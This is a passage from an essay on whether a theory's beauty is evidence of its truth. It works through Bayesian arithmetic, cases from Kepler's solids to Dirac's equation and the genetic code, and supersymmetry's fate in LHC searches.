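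A person can reasonably keep believing a theory after one contrary result. Suppose Einstein was 99% confident in his theory, and an eclipse measurement would contradict it 10% of the time if it were true and always if it were false. After a contrary result, the odds on the theory would be 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 1, or about 10 to 1, so his confidence should fall only to about 91%. If he had started at 50%, it should fall to about 9%. The defiant answer is therefore reasonable only for someone who already has strong evidence, and beauty alone would rarely provide enough.

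### Counting the same evidence twice

Mercury's unexplained motion had been known for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity. Some philosophers have worried that under Bayes' rule this success cannot count in the theory's favor, because we cannot become more confident of a fact we already know. The usual reply, which appears in *Problem of Old Evidence* on the Alignment Forum, is to judge every theory as if we had been considering it from the beginning, and ask how probable each one makes the known facts. General relativity then gets full credit for Mercury, but we should count that credit only once.

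Appeals to elegance make it easy to count the same evidence twice. A physicist might raise their credence in general relativity because it explains Mercury's orbit, then raise it again because the theory is elegant, even though it feels elegant partly because it explains Mercury's orbit so neatly.

We can see how much this matters with some invented numbers. Suppose that every true theory fits a certain known fact, as does one false theory in ten, and that physicists find a theory beautiful 80% of the time if it fits and 5% of the time if it doesn't, whether or not it is true. Fitting the fact therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10. Physicists will find 80% of true theories beautiful and 12.5% of false ones (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%), so beauty on its own has a likelihood ratio of 6.4.

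Among theories that fit the fact, physicists find 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones beautiful, so beauty is no further evidence once we know that a theory fits. The correct ratio for fit and beauty together is therefore still 10. Multiplying the two separate ratios would give 64, which would raise a theory's credence from 1% to about 39% instead of about 9%.

Simplicity can also be counted twice. Someone who has already used the Occam factor to favor a theory for having few adjustable parameters needs a separate reason to favor it again for being simple. Solomonoff's initial weights might provide that reason, but pleasure at how few parameters the theory has does not.

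In this example, a theory's beauty is still useful evidence for someone who cannot check how well the theory fits the facts. A biologist who knows nothing about gravity, and hears only that physicists find a theory beautiful, can reasonably apply the ratio of 6.4, because the physicists' admiration partly reflects facts the biologist has not seen. The physicists have seen those facts, so they should ask how often they would admire a false theory that explained the facts equally well.

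## Beautiful theories that succeeded and beautiful theories that failed

People who trust beauty as a guide to truth often cite Dirac and the double helix, while people who distrust it cite Kepler's solids or Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms were whirlpools. To judge how strong such an example is as evidence, we need to know when people called the theory beautiful, what data they already had, how many rival theories were still viable, and what happened next.

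### Beautiful theories that succeeded

Watson and Crick told each other over lunch that so pretty a structure had to exist, but other people's measurements had already ruled out most of the alternatives. Elkin (2003), in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix*, describes the evidence they had. From photograph 51, an X-ray photograph taken in May 1952, Franklin had worked out that the molecule makes a full turn every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), with ten base pairs to a turn. Watson had seen the photograph. Crick had read a research report in which Franklin placed the phosphates on the outside and described the symmetry of the crystal, and from that symmetry he inferred that the two chains run in opposite directions. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains about equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine.

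Watson and Crick had done badly in 1951 with worse information. They built their first model after Watson misreported the figures from a talk by Franklin, and they put the bases on the outside. Pauling, who was probably the best person in the world at guessing molecular structures, made the same mistake. In an interview, Web of Stories' *Rosalind Franklin's rapid acceptance of the double helix*, Watson is rather dismissive of Franklin but concedes that she might have found the structure if he and Crick had not existed. The double helix is a poor example of beauty as evidence, because by 1953 Watson and Crick had better data but presumably much the same taste.

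Seafloor spreading had more serious rivals. In the early 1960s Hess proposed that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, hardens, and moves away on both sides. Vine and his supervisor, Drummond Matthews, added in 1963 that the rock, as it cools, should record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field has reversed many times, so the seafloor should have stripes of alternating magnetism, in the same order on each side of the ridge.

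This idea is elegant in the sense of getting a lot from a little. Geologists had dated the most recent reversal, from lava on land, to about 700,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from a ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year, the first stripe should end at:

700,000 years × 4.5 cm per year = 31.5 km

Once we know the speed, we can use the dates of the earlier reversals to calculate where all the other stripes should end. In 1966 geologists published a survey of a ridge in the Pacific where the stripes on the two sides were almost mirror images, with edges close to the predicted positions.

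Most geologists had believed that the continents did not move. Another rival theory held that the Earth is expanding, which also neatly explained why the continents fit together. It lost its appeal when seismologists found that old sea floor sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches, so the planet can make new sea floor without growing.

The stripes also show why Hess was less reckless than he sounds in disregarding the old rocks near the ridges. An old rock might end up in the wrong place for many reasons, but it would take an extraordinary coincidence to put a whole series of stripe edges at the right distances on both sides of a ridge. Without the stripes, the elegance of the idea would have been a much worse reason for ignoring the rocks. The geologists Cox and Hart, whom Miyata-Sturm quotes, praised the "elegant simplicity" of plate tectonics, but in a book published about two decades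 after most of their colleagues had accepted it.

Dirac's equation for the electron, published in 1928, is the best of the three for the defenders of beauty. According to relativity, the square of a particle's energy is a sum of squares involving its momentum and its mass. Dirac wanted an equation for the energy itself, which meant taking the square root of that sum without leaving a root sign in the equation. We can see the difficulty with just two terms. Suppose that we want *ax* + *by* to be the square root of *x*² + *y*². Squaring it gives:

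(*ax* + *by*)² = *a*²*x*² + *b*²*y*² + (*ab* + *ba*)*xy*

So *a*² and *b*² must both equal 1, while *ab* + *ba* must equal 0. No ordinary numbers can do this, but matrices (square grids of numbers) can, because the order in which they are multiplied matters and *ab* can equal −*ba*. Dirac needed four-by-four matrices. When he used them, the electron's spin and the correct strength of its magnetism followed from the equation, although he had assumed neither.

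Dirac already had some data. Physicists had measured the spectrum of hydrogen closely and knew that electrons have spin, and Wolfgang Pauli had an equation to which he had added spin as a separate assumption. Dirac's equation had few serious competitors. The case is impressive because his equation also had solutions with negative energy, which he could not get rid of. In 1930 he suggested that they had to do with protons, the only positive particles then known. Other physicists showed that the positive particle would need the same mass as the electron, which ruled out the proton, so in 1931 Dirac predicted a positive electron. Carl Anderson found it in cosmic rays the next year.

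Dirac's 1931 paper contains another, less often mentioned prediction. He showed that quantum mechanics allows magnetic monopoles, particles with a north pole but no south pole or the reverse, and that the existence of even one would explain why electric charge comes in equal units. He thought it would be surprising if nature had made no use of them. Physicists have looked for monopoles for more than ninety years and have not found any. Scientific American's *Beauty Does Not Equal Truth, in Physics or Elsewhere* lists them among the beautiful ideas that experiments have failed to confirm. They may still exist, but the other particle Dirac predicted in that paper, relying on the same taste, was found within a year.

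### The equation Schrödinger held back

Dirac (1963), in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature*, tells a story he had heard from Schrödinger. Schrödinger's first wave equation took relativity into account, but its results for hydrogen disagreed with experiment. He was so disappointed that he gave up for some months. Then he noticed that a rougher version, which ignored relativity, agreed with the observations, and he published that instead. According to Dirac, the first equation disagreed with experiment only because nobody yet knew about the electron's spin. He concludes that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment, and that a bolder Schrödinger could have published a more accurate equation months earlier.

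That moral is a strange one to draw from this story. The equation that Schrödinger put aside, now called the Klein–Gordon equation, is wrong for electrons because it describes particles without spin. It makes the fine splitting of hydrogen's second energy level 8/3 times what it should be. Physicists fixed the discrepancy by adopting Dirac's own equation, not by finding a small error in the experiments. The mismatch with the data was therefore a correct sign that Schrödinger's equation was missing something important.

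Dirac has a point about publishing. The equation turned out to be useful for other particles, and someone might have found the missing piece sooner if Schrödinger had shown people the equation. These are reasons to publish or work on a beautiful theory that disagrees with experiment, but not to believe it. In a 1970 remark that Fu quotes, Dirac went further and wrote that a beautiful theory is more likely to be correct than an ugly one that fits some of the data.

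His advice is also hard to refute. He says that someone who looks for beauty is on a sure line of progress "if one has really a sound insight", so if the theory fails, we can always say that the insight wasn't sound.

### Beautiful theories that failed

Kepler published his theory of the planets' distances in 1596, long before he found that their orbits are ellipses. Six planets were known at the time. Mathematicians had known since antiquity that there are exactly five regular solids, shapes such as the cube whose faces are all identical regular polygons. Kepler imagined each planet moving within a spherical shell, with one of the solids fitted into each of the five gaps between shells. If correct, the theory would have explained both why there were six planets and why they were as far apart as they were. The physicist Frank Wilczek, writing for PBS, includes it among his "Beautiful Losers",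 theories that are gorgeous but wrong.

It also came fairly close. Each solid has a fixed ratio between the sphere that just encloses it and the sphere that just fits inside. We can compare this with modern figures for the gap between two planets, dividing the outer planet's smallest distance from the sun by the inner planet's largest:

| Gap | Solid | Ratio for the solid | Ratio for the planets |
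|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn and Jupiter | cube | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Jupiter and Mars | tetrahedron | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Mars and Earth | dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Earth and Venus | icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Venus and Mercury | octahedron | 1.73 | 1.54 |

Kepler had some freedom in ordering the solids, so the match for Jupiter and Mars is less striking than it might seem. He could put the five solids in 120 different orders, which give 30 different sets of ratios, because the cube and the octahedron share a ratio and so do the dodecahedron and the icosahedron. The errors of up to 12% were also too large even for Brahe's observations. Kepler nonetheless remained fond of the scheme and published a second edition of his book in 1621. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, a seventh planet, which created a new gap with no sixth solid to fill it.

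The vortex theory of atoms was shorter-lived but had more supporters. The historian Helge Kragh's *The Vortex Atom* (2002) describes how it began with smoke rings. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that in a perfect (frictionless) fluid, a ring-shaped whirl can never begin or end. In January 1867 the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, an apparatus for making smoke rings. Within a month, Kelvin proposed that all atoms are ring-shaped whirls in a fluid that fills all of space.

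People liked this theory because the rings were permanent, as atoms had to be. The rings also vibrated in particular ways, which could explain why atoms of each element gave off light of particular colours. Sodium gives off a pair of yellow lines very close together, so Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom might be two rings linked like a chain. The only alternative seemed to be tiny, infinitely hard lumps of matter, whose properties physicists had to assume. James Clerk Maxwell praised the new theory because it needed "nothing but matter and motion". The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff liked it "because it excludes everything else", but added with a sigh that he wished it could explain gravitation.

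It never did. Advocates replied that the mathematics was very hard, which was true. Tait thought that a full account of how two rings collide might take the best mathematicians in Europe two or three generations. Kragh (2017) points out in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts* that the theory could also explain too much. It could perhaps account for the spectrum and weight of chlorine, but it could have accounted equally well for different values of both.

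Kelvin seems to have given up the vortex atom around 1887, after failing for many years to prove that the rings were stable. No experiment refuted the theory, but he decided that the rings would break up, which removed the main reason for thinking they were atoms. He also could not use them to explain electricity, magnetism or gravity. Physicists still admired the theory after it had failed. Oliver Lodge had written in 1883 that one might almost say it "deserves to be true", and in 1903 Albert Michelson wrote that it "ought to be true even if it is not", though by then J. J. Thomson had discovered the electron and almost nobody was still working on vortex atoms.

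The steady-state theory of the universe, which Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed in 1948, started from a single principle. Astronomers already assumed that the universe looks much the same from everywhere, and Bondi and Gold suggested that it also looks much the same at all times, with no beginning or end. Since the galaxies are moving apart, new matter would have to keep appearing to fill the gaps. The rate would be roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, far too slow for anyone to notice.

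The steady-state theory had more than beauty in its favour. In 1948 the best measurements of the universe's expansion implied that any big bang had happened about two billion years ago, which would have made the universe younger than some rocks on Earth. The theory avoided this problem. It was also easy to test, because it required distant galaxies, which we see as they were long ago, to be just like nearby ones.

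In the 1950s astronomers revised their estimates of the distances to the galaxies. This greatly increased the estimated age of the universe, so it no longer conflicted with the age of rocks on Earth. Radio astronomers then counted more faint, distant sources than there should be in a universe that never changes. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a weak microwave glow coming from every direction, which the big bang theory explains as heat left over from a hot early universe. The steady-state theory had no natural explanation for the glow, and Hoyle spent much of the rest of his life trying to find one.

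### Three ways to get twenty

The clearest warning is a theory of the genetic code that matched the known number of amino acids exactly but was wrong. DNA has four bases (A, C, G and T), and cells use it to build proteins out of about twenty amino acids. Two bases in a row allow only 4² = 16 combinations, so a cell needs at least three to specify each amino acid. Three bases allow 4³ = 64 combinations, which left the question of why there are only twenty amino acids.

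Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, found an answer by thinking about how a cell would know where each group of three begins. *Nautilus* gives an example in English. We can read "theboyatepieandham" without spaces, partly because starting one letter late gives "heb oya tep", which is nonsense. Suppose that the genetic code works in the same way, so that any sequence of meaningful triplets makes sense only if the cell starts reading in the right place. Then the argument is short:

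1. AAA must be meaningless. Otherwise two of them in a row would give AAAAAA, in which the cell could read AAA from several starting points. The same goes for CCC, GGG and TTT, which leaves 60 triplets.
2. The other 60 fall into groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as AGT, GTA and TAG.
3. Only one triplet in each group can have a meaning. If AGT does, then AGTAGT must be allowed, and it contains both GTA and TAG, so those must be nonsense.
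4. So there can be at most 60 / 3 = 20 meaningful triplets.

Crick and his colleagues also wrote out a set of twenty triplets that meets the requirement. The requirement had nothing to do with counting amino acids, yet it produced the right number. Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, says that the idea quickly captivated scientists and that researchers spent the next few years looking for results that agreed with it.

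But others had also arrived at twenty. The physicist George Gamow had earlier proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped gaps between the bases. There are 64 possible diamonds, and treating certain mirror images as the same leaves exactly twenty kinds. By 1955 Gamow and Martynas Yčas had another code, and *The Roots of Bioinformatics* explains that the order of the bases in a triplet makes no difference in it. That gives 4 triplets with three identical bases, 12 with two identical, and 4 with all different, which again makes twenty. All three codes elegantly produced the right number, but they contradict one another, so at least two had to be wrong, and in fact all three were.

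The number twenty was not very secure. Roth recounts that Gamow took a list of 25 amino acids and kept the first twenty because his code had room for no more. Watson and Crick then wrote a better list, also of twenty, which happens to be correct, but they had little biochemical basis for stopping there.

In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made an artificial strand of RNA, the chemical copy of DNA that cells use to build proteins. It contained only the base U, which takes the place of T in RNA. When they added it to the contents of broken-up bacteria, the mixture produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. So UUU stands for an amino acid, which is impossible in a code without commas. As *A role for circular code properties in translation* notes, cells use all 64 triplets. Several triplets often stand for the same amino acid, and three mean "stop".

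Crick and his colleagues were suitably cautious about their theory. They opened their note with Francis Bacon's remark that nature is much subtler than argument, and ended it by saying that the idea might conceivably matter to biology but "in any case it makes a nice problem". When they published it in 1957, they wrote that their assumptions were too precarious for them to feel much confidence. They found the theory beautiful but did not treat its beauty as strong evidence, though some of their readers were less careful.

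### The theory that the proton killed

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that the strong force, the weak force and electromagnetism are aspects of a single force. Their symmetry, SU(5), is the smallest of its type that can contain the symmetries of all three. The lightest family of matter has fifteen particles, counting the different colours and spin directions of quarks and electrons separately, and these fit exactly into a set of five and a set of ten. The theory also explained why the electric charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, which is close to a coincidence in the Standard Model. Georgi and Glashow admitted that their speculations might be idle, but argued that the scheme's "uniqueness and simplicity" were reason enough to take it seriously.

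There was a price. If quarks and electrons belong to the same set, then the new force can turn one into the other, and the proton, which is made of quarks, must eventually fall apart. A typical calculation for the simplest version of the theory put the proton's average lifetime at about 4.5 × 10²⁹ years, give or take a factor of 50. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, but nobody has to watch one proton for that long, because it is possible to watch a lot of protons at once. A tonne of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁹ of them. If the lifetime were 10³⁰ years, then 3,300 tonnes of water should produce this many decays a year:

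3,300 × 3.3 × 10²⁹ / 10³⁰ ≈ 1,100

Physicists put a detector with about that much usable water in an Ohio salt mine and, in the early 1980s, saw no convincing decays. By 2020, the much larger Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan had shown that the proton's lifetime is at least 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for the kind of decay SU(5) favours, a limit about a thousand times the top of the predicted range.

This refutes the simplest version of SU(5) but not the general idea of a unified force, since more complicated versions allow the proton to live longer. However, the theory's admirers had loved it because it was the simplest, so each complication that makes it consistent with the experiments also removes some of the reason to believe it.

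### Ugly theories that succeeded

Dirac disliked quantum electrodynamics (QED) all his life because of its infinities, and his 1963 article explains where they arise. The electron's measured charge is the sum of an original charge, which appears in the equations, and a correction from the electron's interaction with everything else. The correction is infinite, so physicists have to suppose that the original charge is also infinite, with the opposite sign, and that the two add up to a finite charge.

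The results were remarkable all the same. In suitable units, Dirac's own beautiful equation makes the strength of the electron's magnetism exactly 2. In the late 1940s, experimenters found that the true value is larger by a proportion of 0.00119, with an uncertainty of 0.00005. Julian Schwinger calculated the difference in 1948, using the methods that Dirac objected to. With the fine-structure constant, α, at about 1/137, the first correction is:

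α / 2π = 1 / (137 × 2π) ≈ 0.00116

So the ugly theory corrected the beautiful one, and physicists had no other theory that could. Dirac conceded that the agreement with experiment was extremely good and that people valued the method for this reason, "in spite of its illogical character".

Dirac may have been partly right about the ugliness of renormalization. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson and others argued that the infinities arise from applying the theory at distances so small that we have no reason to trust it. On that view, renormalization is a sensible way to separate what we can measure from what we don't know, and many physicists no longer find it distasteful. Dirac was therefore complaining about a real gap in the physics of 1950, but he was mistaken to treat it as evidence that the theory was on the wrong track.

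Physicists still use the Standard Model, which SU(5) was meant to simplify and which Hawking called ugly. Its original version has nineteen unexplained numbers, and there are about 26 if we include the masses of neutrinos, which physicists added after finding in 1998 that neutrinos have mass. Most of the numbers are the masses of particles or describe how readily one type of particle turns into another. Physicists have to measure them and put them into the model. Yet experimenters have found every particle that the model required, including the W and Z particles in 1983, the top quark in 1995 and the Higgs boson in 2012.

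### Why there is no success rate

It is harder to think of ugly theories that failed, but there are some. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested explaining Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. Nobody seems to have found this attractive, and within about ten years better calculations of the moon's motion had ruled it out. With that case added, the table looks like this:

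| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Called beautiful | Double helix; seafloor spreading; Dirac's equation | Kepler's solids; vortex atoms; steady-state universe; comma-free code; simplest SU(5) |
| Called ugly | Quantum electrodynamics; Standard Model | Hall's law of gravity |

We shouldn't prefer ugly theories just because two of the three in the table succeeded, compared with three of the eight beautiful ones. Physicists must have thought of thousands of ugly ideas that didn't work, and the table includes only one of them because nobody writes books about the rest. The success rate of beautiful theories also depends on which ones we include. Adding general relativity or leaving out Kepler would raise it, while adding Arthur Eddington's attempt to derive the constants of nature by pure thought, which Kragh puts on a "long list of grand failures", would lower it.

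Philosophers have run into this problem with a more careful collection of cases. Kragh describes a project from the 1980s that tested general claims about how science develops against sixteen historical cases, from Copernicus to modern particle physics. He thinks it failed partly because the choice of cases was rather arbitrary, and different ones would have given different results. Gold, one of the steady-state theorists, was more pessimistic and compared learning from the history of science to forecasting the next game of roulette. Kragh thinks that goes too far. History can show, for example, that a beautiful theory can fail, since one case is enough, but it can't easily show how often beautiful theories fail.

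Every failure in the table also comes from someone famous for other reasons. We know about Kepler's solids because Kepler went on to discover the laws of planetary motion, and about the comma-free code because Crick had helped discover the double helix. If an unknown schoolteacher in 1596 had matched the planets to some other set of shapes, we would probably never have heard of it. Wilczek writes that physicists, like surgeons, bury their failures. Kragh makes a similar point about the old principle that whatever is possible must exist, which has helped physicists predict new particles. He says there is a failure for every success, and that we know the successes better because "history is written by the victors".

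Success also changes what people find beautiful. Hossenfelder, quoted in Scientific American, complains that many physicists remember the cases where beauty worked and decide in hindsight that "the wrong ideas were not all that beautiful". Ideas that prove right can also come to seem more beautiful. The real genetic code looked like a mess beside Crick's. In 1998, Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared it with a million random alternatives and found only one that was better at limiting the damage from copying and reading errors. Biologists can now admire its redundancy as a clever design, which few would have done in 1961.

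These effects can be large. Suppose scientists propose 100 beautiful theories and 100 ugly ones, and 10 of each succeed, so beauty makes no difference. Later generations remember all 20 successes and come to see half of the ugly successes as beautiful. They forget most of the failures and remember only 5 as beautiful. They will then recall 15 beautiful successes and 5 beautiful failures, a success rate of 75%, when the true rate was 10%.

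For the double helix and the magnetic stripes, detailed measurements had excluded most of the alternatives or were about to. But Kepler and Crick were each trying to explain little more than a small whole number, and there are many ways to arrive at six or twenty. We would expect this difference from the arithmetic of many rivals, but it hardly counts as further confirmation, because the same cases could have suggested other patterns.

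### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use judgements that people wrote down before they knew the answer, and Dirac's 1963 article contains some. He was fairly sure that physicists would one day explain why the constant now written as 1/α is close to 137. He also guessed that Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, would turn out to depend on the charge of the electron and the speed of light. His reason was partly aesthetic, because the alternative would put a square root in the basic equations, where he thought square roots do not occur. He called it a safe guess that the uncertainty relations of quantum mechanics would not survive in their present form. More than sixty years later, none of this has happened. Three guesses by one man prove very little, and he set no deadline, but they are better evidence than examples chosen because of how they turned out.

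A proper test would need a full list of candidate theories, including the dull and ugly ones. The list might be every explanation of a certain puzzle that appeared in the main journals over ten years. Before the decisive data came in, several judges would rate each theory for beauty without knowing who had proposed it. They would separately rate how well it fitted the facts already known. Otherwise a high score for beauty might only mean that the theory explained those facts, and the test would count that evidence twice.

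The researchers would also have to say in advance what counts as success and when they will check. Without a deadline, a beautiful theory can stay on the list of promising candidates for as long as it has supporters. In 1898, more than thirty years after Kelvin proposed vortex atoms, the American physicist Silas Holman could still argue that the theory's failure to explain several important classes of phenomena "constitutes no disproof".

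Testing whether beauty predicts success would also take many theories. If 20% of beautiful theories succeeded but only 10% of ugly ones did, the difference would be useful, but we would need about 200 theories of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Fundamental physics settles far fewer than 400 theories in a lifetime. A test would be more practical in a field where experiments are quick, such as chemistry or molecular biology, but a sense of beauty that works for enzymes might not work for quantum gravity.

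Even then, beautiful theories would probably get more attention. Dozens of physicists and mathematicians worked on vortex atoms, and others built huge water tanks to test SU(5), while hardly anyone spent much time on Hall's exponent. Extra work gives researchers more chances to refute a theory, but also more chances to repair it. They could reduce this problem by comparing theories that had received similar attention, or by persuading a laboratory to choose at random which of its proposed explanations to test first.

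## Supersymmetry: an elegant theory put to the test

Supersymmetry comes closer to a fair test of beauty as evidence than most of the historical cases. Physicists called it elegant, and some of them wrote down what they expected to find if it was true, years before they had a machine that could test for it.

Supersymmetry would connect fermions, such as electrons and quarks, which make up matter, with bosons, most of which carry forces, as the photon does for electromagnetism. Each particle would have a partner in the other class with the same charges and a spin that differs by one half. Physicists call the partners of quarks squarks, those of electrons and their relatives sleptons, and those of the Higgs boson higgsinos. The gluino is the partner of the gluon, which carries the strong force.

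Supersymmetry appealed to physicists partly because it seemed inevitable. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under fairly general assumptions, the symmetries of space and time can't be combined with the symmetries that relate particles, except in a trivial way. In 1975 three other physicists showed that if we also allow symmetries that turn fermions into bosons, supersymmetry is the only nontrivial way to combine them. So if nature has any further symmetry of this sort, it has to be supersymmetry.

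### Three promises and their price

Supersymmetry was also elegant because so much followed from one assumption. It offered a candidate for dark matter, allowed the strengths of three forces to converge at high energy, and provided a way to keep the Higgs boson light.

The strengths of the forces change slowly with energy. If we plot the inverse of each strength against the logarithm of the energy, we get three nearly straight lines. Two such lines will usually cross somewhere, but three will cross at a single point only by luck or for a reason, such as the forces being aspects of one force (as in SU(5)). In a simple calculation with only the known particles, the lines for the two weakest forces cross at about 10¹³ GeV, and those for the two strongest at about 10¹⁷ GeV (a proton's mass is equivalent to a little under 1 GeV). Supersymmetric partners change the slopes. If they are light enough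 for a large collider to produce, both crossings move to about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV, although nobody had designed the theory to make the lines meet.

Dark matter is the invisible substance that makes up roughly 85% of the matter in the universe. If the lightest partner could not decay, the ones produced in the early universe would still be around, which would make it a natural candidate for dark matter. Its stability requires an assumption beyond supersymmetry itself, a rule called R-parity, under which partners can appear or disappear only in pairs. Theorists also wanted this rule because without something like it protons could decay far too quickly.

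A bigger drawback was the doubled list of particles and the 105 possible parameters, which led Branahl to question the theory's "much-vaunted beauty". Nearly all of those parameters are needed because the symmetry can't be exact. If it were, each partner would have the same mass as the original particle, and physicists would have found the electron's partner decades ago. So only a version with broken symmetry could describe our world, not the exact version that people admired. Since nobody knows what breaks the symmetry, theorists have to allow for almost every way the partners' masses and mixtures could turn out.

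The number of free parameters in supersymmetry is a more serious problem than the doubling of particles for anyone who wants to treat the theory's elegance as evidence. Antimatter had already doubled the list of matter particles, and that didn't count against Dirac's equation. But a theory with so many adjustable parameters makes vague predictions, so a successful one is only weak evidence for it.

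### Why the Higgs boson seemed to need help

The Higgs boson's mass is the sum of an original value and a correction from its interactions with every other particle, much like the electron's charge in the theory Dirac disliked. Hossenfelder, whose explanation Butterfield quotes at length, puts the correction at about 10¹⁴ times the mass we observe. The original value must then cancel the correction to fourteen digits and differ in the fifteenth. (The equations actually give the square of the mass, and there the match would have to run to about 28 digits.)

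The figure of 10¹⁴ holds only if nothing beyond the Standard Model affects the Higgs boson below about 10¹⁶ GeV, roughly the energy where the forces might unite. That energy is about 10¹⁴ times the Higgs boson's mass of 125 GeV. If new particles change the calculation at 1,000 GeV, the enormous correction does not arise.

All three of Butterfield's senses of naturalness apply to this case, though not equally well. In the broadest sense, which is that a theory should avoid coincidences, the Higgs mass should have some explanation. Butterfield is not much persuaded by this, because he follows David Hume in thinking that explanations have to end in brute facts somewhere, and the Higgs mass could be one.

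The second sense, against near-cancelling differences, fits the Higgs mass best. In his example of *p* = *q* − *r*, changing *q* by one part in a trillion doubles *p*. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a measure of this kind of fragility, which is now standard. It compares the percentage change in a result with the percentage change in the parameter that caused it. For a result *p* and a parameter *q*:

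sensitivity = | (*q* / *p*) × (d*p* / d*q*) |

With *p* = *q* − *r*, the derivative is 1, so the sensitivity is just *q*/*p*:

1,000,000.000001 / 0.000001 ≈ 10¹²

A theory scores close to 1 if its results change about as much as their causes. Barbieri and Giudice suggested accepting scores up to 10, and others have since allowed 30, 100 or more.

In the third sense, the value must be typical. One version requires a probability distribution over the values the mass could have had, but it is hard to say where we would get one, since we have only one universe to look at. Butterfield agrees with Hossenfelder that nobody really knows what it would mean to call a law of nature probable. In the other version, which avoids probability, physicists take a range of similar theories at very high energies and work out what each implies at the energies we can reach. If small differences between the theories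 at high energies become huge at lower ones, the value we see is fine-tuned, though someone still has to decide which differences count as small.

Supersymmetry deals with the cancellation by supplying a reason for it. Fermions and bosons push the Higgs mass in opposite directions, so the contributions from a particle and its partner cancel exactly if the two have equal masses. If the partner is heavier, something is left over. As a rough guide, the leftover in the square of the Higgs mass is about the square of the mass of the top squark, the partner of the heaviest quark:

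| Top squark mass | Remaining cancellation needed |
|---|---|
| 125 GeV | none |
| 1,250 GeV | about 1 part in 100 |
| 12,500 GeV | about 1 part in 10,000 |

Supersymmetry alone doesn't fix the partner particles' masses, which could be far too heavy for any collider to produce. The theory became testable only because naturalness implies that those masses should be near the Higgs boson's.

### What physicists expected

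In 2001 the physicist Gordon Kane wrote that, if the whole approach was valid, the partners' masses "cannot be very much larger than the Z-boson mass". The Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force, has a mass of 91 GeV. An earlier collider at CERN had by then ruled out most electrically charged partners lighter than that, so Kane was predicting that the partners were only slightly too heavy to have been detected.

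Not everyone was so definite. Butterfield thinks it would be wrong to say that physicists predicted partners at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). He suggests "we would have been pleased to see it" instead. That seems too lenient toward Kane, who had said what it would mean if the partners were much heavier. It also fits poorly with what people who did the searches remember. Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, recalls that her colleagues on CMS, one of the LHC's two largest experiments, greeted the first data "with high expectations". They began with what she calls "vanilla" supersymmetry, in which the partners are light and easy to spot.

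The first important result was the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, with a mass of about 125 GeV. This was a modest success for the simplest supersymmetric version of the Standard Model, in which the lightest Higgs boson can't be much heavier than about 135 GeV. A mass of 150 GeV would have refuted that version, while the Standard Model could have accommodated it. However, the basic equations of the supersymmetric version put the mass below that of the Z boson. The partners have to add a large correction to raise it to 125 GeV, and this usually requires heavy top squarks, which bring the fine-tuning back.

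### What the collider found

The LHC smashes protons together, and any partners it made would usually appear in pairs. Each would quickly decay into ordinary particles and the lightest partner, which would escape undetected. Experimenters therefore look for collisions in which the visible particles' sideways momentum doesn't balance, as if something unseen had carried some of it off. Neutrinos also escape undetected, so experimenters have to calculate how many such collisions the Standard Model predicts and look for extra ones.

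Experimenters have found no convincing excess of collisions. From this they can set a lower limit on a partner's mass, because the LHC would produce heavier partners more rarely. If theorists expect thirty extra collisions for a gluino of a certain mass and experimenters see none, they can rule out that mass. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means roughly that if the partner existed and behaved as assumed, experiments would see so little sign of it at most 5% of the time.

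The strongest limits now lie well above 1,000 GeV. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025), from the other of the two large experiments, uses data from 2015 to 2018 and from 2022 to 2023 to rule out gluinos below 2,250 GeV in the type of decay it studied. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports a combined limit of 1,230 GeV for top squarks. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (CMS Collaboration, 2026), published in November, looks for collisions that produced two electrons or muons of opposite charge. It finds no excess and extends the limits on sleptons and on charginos, which are mixtures of the partners of the charged W and Higgs bosons.

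| Partner | Masses ruled out, at best, up to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 2,250 GeV | *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* |
| Squarks of the lighter families | 1,700 GeV | *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* |
| Top squark | 1,230 GeV | Greco |
| Chargino | 1,120 GeV | *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* |
| Slepton | 700 GeV | *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* |
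| Higgsino, if it is the dark matter | 210 GeV | Sekmen |

The gluino limit is about 25 times the mass of the Z boson, which is hard to describe as not "very much larger".

These limits are best cases. Most searches use simplified models, which assume that only two or three partners are light enough to matter and that they always decay in one particular way. The limits also weaken if the lightest partner is nearly as heavy as its parent, because little energy is left to make visible particles. In the CMS search, for example, the limit on top squarks is only 500 to 540 GeV for one range of mass differences.

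The simplification can also make a limit too weak. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) points out that the usual squark search treats the gluino as infinitely heavy. A gluino of finite mass would increase squark production at the LHC. If it is no more than about three times as heavy as the squarks, a rough extrapolation from the same data raises the lower limit on squark mass to above 2,400 GeV.

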